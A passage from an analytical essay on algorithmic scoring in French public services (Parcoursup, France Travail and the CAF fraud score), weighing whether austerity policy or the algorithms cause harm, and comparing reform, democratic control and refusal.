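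Courses still rank applicants by their own criteria, according to a parliamentary report from the present Assemblée nationale, elected in 2024. The report also discusses whether courses should see an applicant's school and how to make marks from different schools comparable. Parcoursup supports the austerity part of Guillaud's thesis in the limited sense that it allocates places that public funding has kept scarce. Its effect on inequality depends on how each course weights its criteria.

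### Job seekers: scores that few outsiders have seen

France Travail, the public employment service, helps job seekers find work and checks whether they are looking for it. A score could estimate how easily someone will find a job, so that advisers can help the people who need it most, or it could be used to select people for checks.

The union federation Solidaires' *IA et algorithme de profilage* (2024), a leaflet for staff, warns of "suspicion" and "employability" scores. It quotes from a file for a works council meeting on 3 May 2024, which gives the aim as helping to reach full employment by 2027. The quotation shows what management hoped for but doesn't explain how a score works. For details, the leaflet refers readers to an article by La Quadrature du Net, so the union and the association are not independent sources, at least on technical matters.

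Socialist MPs had tried to obtain the formula earlier, when the service was still called Pôle emploi. In an amendment tabled in the Assemblée nationale, they demanded its publication and wrote that low income, a disadvantaged neighbourhood, single motherhood and birth outside France appeared to worsen a person's score. They based this unverified list on what they called the rare information available. In a companion amendment, they complained that the algorithm remained unavailable even after an appeal to the commission on access to administrative documents.

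The MPs also argued that random checks preserve equality between job seekers, which is correct if equality means that everyone has the same chance of being checked. But findings about the CAF can't fill the gaps in what is known about France Travail, because the two bodies look for different things. An inspector can work out an overpayment from documents, while "not looking hard enough for a job" is a judgement about behaviour. A model trained on past findings would learn from what past inspectors considered insufficient effort. Random samples, which protect the CAF formula from this problem, would help less here because the data would still reflect the inspectors' standards.

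Olcina's report on the system that France Travail was testing in July 2026 shows that the agency is working on the kind of targeting a union feared. The system's weights, its error rate and the number of job seekers affected are unconfirmed, as is any decision to use it nationwide.

The tools for advisers are better documented. The Japanese labour research institute JILPT (2025) surveyed them and describes two that use models from the French company Mistral. ChatFT helps staff to write, and MatchFT supports their exchanges with job seekers. France Travail argues in its defence that AI should assist advisers, not replace them, by taking over repetitive paperwork and leaving more time for people.

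That defence is less reassuring because staffing is uncertain. Since 1 January 2025, everyone on the RSA has had to register with France Travail. According to JILPT (2025), there is concern that the influx will leave the agency short of staff, and the agency is considering using AI to fill the gap. Advisers might then use the time saved on paperwork to handle more people rather than to spend longer with each one.

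Recommendations can also be bad. In *Pertinence des recommandations algorithmiques de France Travail*, the MP Thierry Frappé asked the government about graduates with five years of higher education who had received suggestions for seasonal jobs unrelated to their training. He cited testimonies and press reports but no error rate, so it is unclear whether such suggestions were rare or typical.

If the test becomes routine, France Travail will be the clearest example of control among the three systems, because it checks how people spend their days as well as what they have declared. For now, the case supports the austerity argument more firmly, because a legal duty to register has brought in more people and the service is looking to software to make up for a shortage of staff.

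## The proposed responses and the disputes over them

The book's list of remedies is unconfirmed, as are its reviews and any reply by Guillaud. The proposed responses below come from his interviews and articles between 2021 and November 2026 and go well beyond correcting formulas.

| Response | Date | Who would act | What would change | Harm it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge benefit services by their generosity and reach | 2021 | Ministers and heads of benefit funds | Recovering money would no longer count as the main success | Austerity |
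| Use data to find people who are owed money | 2021 | Benefit offices | Offices would contact people who haven't claimed | Austerity, inequality |
| Make digital technology part of a left-wing programme | 2021 | Parties, then a government | Public systems would serve social justice | All three |
| Criticise technology democratically and in its particular setting | September 2026 | Unions, public services, local authorities | More people would have a say in what the state builds | Mainly control |
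| Organise tech workers | November 2026 | Employees of technology firms | The people who build systems could resist their employers | Mainly control |

The first of these would cost the most. Suppose 10,000 households are each entitled to 200 euros a month and 30% of them don't claim it, the average rate in the estimate Guillaud cited. Reaching all of them would cost 7.2 million euros a year, while recovering 1,000 overpayments of 600 euros would bring in 0.6 million. The better a benefit fund did on Guillaud's measure, the more it would spend, and the worse it would look to the finance ministry. The proposal is therefore a fair test of his thesis, because a government that pays for better fraud scores but not for outreach reveals something about its priorities.

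To find people who are owed money, an office would have to compare incomes, rents and family situations across several databases, much as it would to find people who owe money. Guillaud objects to this kind of file-matching when he discusses control. He can reasonably reply that mistakes matter less here, since a person selected by mistake gets a useless letter rather than a visit from an inspector. But a later minister could use the same data to decide whom to inspect.

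The most recent idea comes from the United States. Guillaud (2026), in *De la résistance des travailleurs de la tech contre l'oligarchie*, presents three extracts from *Against Tech Oligarchy*, by JS Tan, a doctoral student at MIT, and Clarissa Redwine, who helped create the union at the crowdfunding company Kickstarter. They cover the rise and decline of tech workers' power, the slump after the pandemic that pushed the industry's billionaires towards Trump, and ways to revive the workers' movement. Publishing extracts commits Guillaud to less than making a proposal would. The idea also suits firms better than benefit offices, because the CNAF designs its own score and a strike in California wouldn't affect it. The nearest French equivalent is probably a union like Solidaires, whose members at France Travail would have to work with the scores the union warns about.

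### Whether the algorithm or the policy is the cause

Vincent Dubois's research provides the best support for blaming policy. In *Contrôler les assistés* (2021), he traces the tightening of French welfare checks back to the mid-1990s, when politicians took up benefit fraud as a cause. The CNAF adopted data mining nationally only around 2011, some fifteen years later, so the score can't have started the trend. But Dubois also describes how data mining concentrated checks on the most precarious claimants.

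University admission supports the same conclusion. In *Mission flash sur Parcoursup*, Courbon and Gumbs (2026) told fellow members of parliament that the platform, officially a guidance tool, also regulates demand because there are not enough places. France has more school-leavers with the baccalauréat to admit than ever before. Without Parcoursup, universities would still need a way to decide whom to turn away. In 2017, Parcoursup's predecessor drew lots for some oversubscribed courses, which also caused an outcry.

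The first argument for blaming the algorithm is that it makes monthly scoring of every household affordable. No government could hire enough staff to do this by hand. A formula also makes a political choice less visible. The essay on Parcoursup in La Vie des idées calls this "instrumentation", meaning government through tools whose settings pass for technical choices. A minister who announced that inspectors would visit poor families more often than rich ones would immediately face questions in parliament. The CAF offices did roughly this for years with a list of coefficients, and the controversy began only after campaigners had analysed the code.

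The invented office with 1,000 checks helps to separate the two causes. A return to random selection would cut a lone parent's chance of a check from 5% to 1%. If the office kept targeting lone parents but the government halved the number of inspectors, the chance would fall to 2.5%. The budget determines how many people go through a check, and the score determines who they are. Someone who cares mostly about inequality between groups should therefore worry more about the score, and someone who cares about the total burden of checks should look first at the policy. (What happens after a check, such as a suspended payment, is almost entirely policy.)

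Real offices change several things at once, which makes the question hard to settle. Angèle Christin's *Metrics at Work* (2020) shows what a useful comparison might look like. She observed a French and an American news site that both used software to measure their traffic. According to the review in La Vie des idées (2021), French editors seemed more sensitive to clicks than their American counterparts. If similar software has different effects in two newsrooms, the newsroom must account for part of the effect. A similar study of welfare would follow offices that use the same score but have different staffing levels or penalties. Researchers need this kind of study as well as the CNAF's planned comparison with random selection, which holds the institution constant and changes how it picks files.

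Documents could settle the narrower question of why the CNAF built its score. The French state and the CNAF sign multi-year agreements that set the fund's objectives and resources. If the papers behind one of these agreements showed that officials cut posts because they expected the score to replace inspectors, Guillaud would have the evidence that his 2021 interview lacked. He already has some support for his more general claim about motive. Université Laval, presenting a handbook that teaches civil servants to prevent bias, says that public services introduced AI mainly for efficiency and lower costs, although some people also defend it as neutral. The handbook takes a reformist approach, so radicals aren't the only ones who make this point. But the statement is about public services in general and can't show why the CNAF built its score.

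The researcher Maud Barret Bertelloni makes a related objection to the whole field, arguing that many studies isolate public algorithms from the institutions that use them. A reader of such a study might learn every weight in a formula and still not know what an inspector does with the resulting list, or whether a claimant who appeals is likely to win.

Guillaud has largely conceded her point about causes. In 2022 he attributed the spread of digital technology to the pursuit of money. In his September 2026 review of Irénée Régnauld's *La sommation technologique*, he highlights a passage in which Régnauld plays down the idea of a "technofascism" inherent in digital technology. Régnauld sees instead a "fascisation ordinaire de l'Etat" (an ordinary drift of the state towards fascism), which he traces to wider police powers, tougher migration law, an administrative culture of keeping files and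 a "hunt for the poor". Anyone who agrees with that passage must accept that the trouble would continue even if the state switched off its software.

His method is more exposed to the objection. In his interviews, Guillaud goes from housing benefit to school marks to delivery riders within a few pages and seldom shows how any one office works, whereas Dubois studied inspectors at work. This matters because much of what happens to CAF claimants depends on things that a study of the formula would miss, such as tips from the police or an inspector's decision to depart from the list. Guillaud's best defence is that he is a journalist looking for a pattern across many institutions, which specialists who study one office may never see. That's reasonable, but a common pattern in the software doesn't prove a common cause. On the evidence from family benefits and university admission, policy is the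 main cause of austerity and of the demand for control. The algorithm has a larger independent role in inequality.

### Reform, democratic control or refusal

People who agree on the cause can disagree about what to do with the systems. The case for reform relies on rights that mostly exist already. Under a French law of 2016, an administration that bases an individual decision on an algorithm must say so in the decision. If the person affected asks, it must also explain which data it used and how it weighted them in that case. European data protection law restricts fully automated decisions. The Défenseur des droits wants such guarantees to work in practice, and its 2024 recommendations concern transparency, users' rights and real human intervention.

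Reform can help people soon, without a change of government. A woman whose benefit has stopped because the office thinks her son still lives with her can win her case this month if she learns the reason. Reform mainly addresses control, because it gives claimants and officials some power over the result. It does much less about austerity, since claimants can receive a full explanation and still be refused.

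Another problem is that the rights apply most clearly to decisions, such as an amount or a rejection. A risk score only selects a file for a check, and an official decides about the money afterwards, so an administration can argue that the score was not a decision. But being selected can still mean that a claimant has to find three months of bank statements. A reform that also covered scores used for targeting would therefore do more than better enforcement of the present rules.

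Enforcement is poor too. In April 2025 the technology-ethics podcast Trench Tech interviewed Soizic Pénicaud about French administrations' failure to meet their legal duties of transparency. Pénicaud used to work at Etalab, the state's open-data department, and has since co-founded an observatory of public algorithms. A reformer will conclude from this failure that the law needs penalties, while an opponent will conclude that administrations tolerate these rights as long as nobody uses them.

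Some more ambitious reformers want to change a system's goals. La Vie des idées' *Parcoursup ou la sélection par les algorithmes* (2021) suggests that admission could become fairer, but only by "educating" the algorithms. This goes further than transparency, because a committee could publish its criteria in full and go on favouring the same schools. But better settings would help only where the committee wanted a different result.

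In his paper on automated bureaucracy, Félix Tréguer, a researcher and long-standing member of La Quadrature du Net, presents a starker choice between accommodating it and opposing it. Accommodation is dangerous because each improvement makes a system easier to defend. For example, the CNAF has removed nationality and address, the criteria that were hardest to justify in public, from the CAF score, but it still scores every household every month.

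There is also a good argument for refusal that doesn't depend on how the present government behaves. Files and scores outlast the people who commission them, so a future minister who wanted to be much harsher could lower the cut-off and raise the penalties without building anything. Safeguards that rest on a fund's internal policy would not last long under such a minister. If the system had already been abolished, rebuilding it would at least take time and money.

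But refusing all calculation would hurt claimants first, because nobody could pay millions of households without computers. Individuals also have few ways to refuse on their own. ANAS cites *Obfuscation*, by Finn Brunton and Helen Nissenbaum, a book about hiding from surveillance by producing misleading data. Someone browsing the web can do that fairly safely, but a benefit claimant who does it has made a false declaration.

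Régnauld rejects both total refusal, which he says is often powerless, and resigned acceptance. He notes that protesters can occupy the site of a giant farm reservoir, while digital infrastructure is scattered and harder to target. The French are also among the world's most active users of generative AI, which makes a mass boycott unlikely. These are good points about AI in general, but they are weaker arguments against refusing one particular score. The CAF score is a single program under one national fund, and a court or a minister could end it with one decision.

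Régnauld himself proposes democratic control over how technology is designed. He wants society to scale back technology where it should and give the rest an openly debated purpose. Unions would act in workplaces, and public services and local authorities would organise the discussion of needs. He also proposes a right not to digitise some activities, or to reverse their digitisation, and social ownership of infrastructure under democratic control. Of the three positions, his comes closest to addressing the cause Dubois identifies, because it gives more people a say in the policy as well as the program.

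It is also the vaguest about who would decide. Unions, employers and family associations already sit on the CNAF's board, and the fund built its score anyway, so that kind of representation evidently isn't enough. A stronger version would give claimants a vote on the criteria, or require the fund to justify a score in public before using it. Even then, a majority might vote for harsh checks on a minority, since most voters don't receive the RSA. The right not to digitise also has a practical limit, because a claimant who fills in a paper form will still get a score if a clerk types the answers into the same database.

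The three camps are closer on the CAF score than on technology in general. If the CNAF's planned tests show that the score adds little, reformers, advocates of democratic control and opponents could all agree to drop it. If it adds a lot, reformers would probably keep it with better safeguards, and advocates of democratic control would ask claimants whether to keep it. Opponents would still reject it, whatever its error rate, because their objection concerns power over people. Evidence can settle part of the dispute between reformers and advocates of democratic control. Reformers need to show that explanations lead to more corrected decisions, and advocates of democratic control need a case in which the people affected took part and the system changed as a result.

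Guillaud used to sound closer to the opponents. In 2021 he told Berthier that fairer digital projects existed but remained marginal and short of money, and cited *Contre l'alternumérisme*, a book that attacks hopes for a gentler digital technology. But a shortage of money is an odd reason to give up on these projects, since a government could fund them. The title of his 2022 interview with Souveraine Tech leaves even less room for such projects, as it describes every cog of digital technology as "entièrement" (entirely) at the service of a more radical capitalism.

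By September 2026 Guillaud was praising Régnauld for resisting simplistic calls to merge with technology or to "tout brûler" (burn everything). This places him nearest to the supporters of democratic control, but he is closer to technology's opponents than to its promoters. He disagrees with the opponents about strategy, as an ally, but writes with open contempt about French technology evangelists and investors, whom he associates with cuts to public services and, in some cases, the far right. Hors Série's *Un technofascisme à la française* (2026), which introduces an interview with Régnauld, likewise describes a "techno-reactionary" bloc.

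Régnauld considers the criticism that these systems don't work already partly irrelevant, because people have adopted them and their uses are becoming locked in. Guillaud repeatedly makes this criticism when he claims that calculations are more often faulty than not, so Régnauld's argument should trouble him more than the review suggests. Guillaud's claim will also lose force wherever the systems improve, and he would then have to rely on his objection to the purposes they serve.
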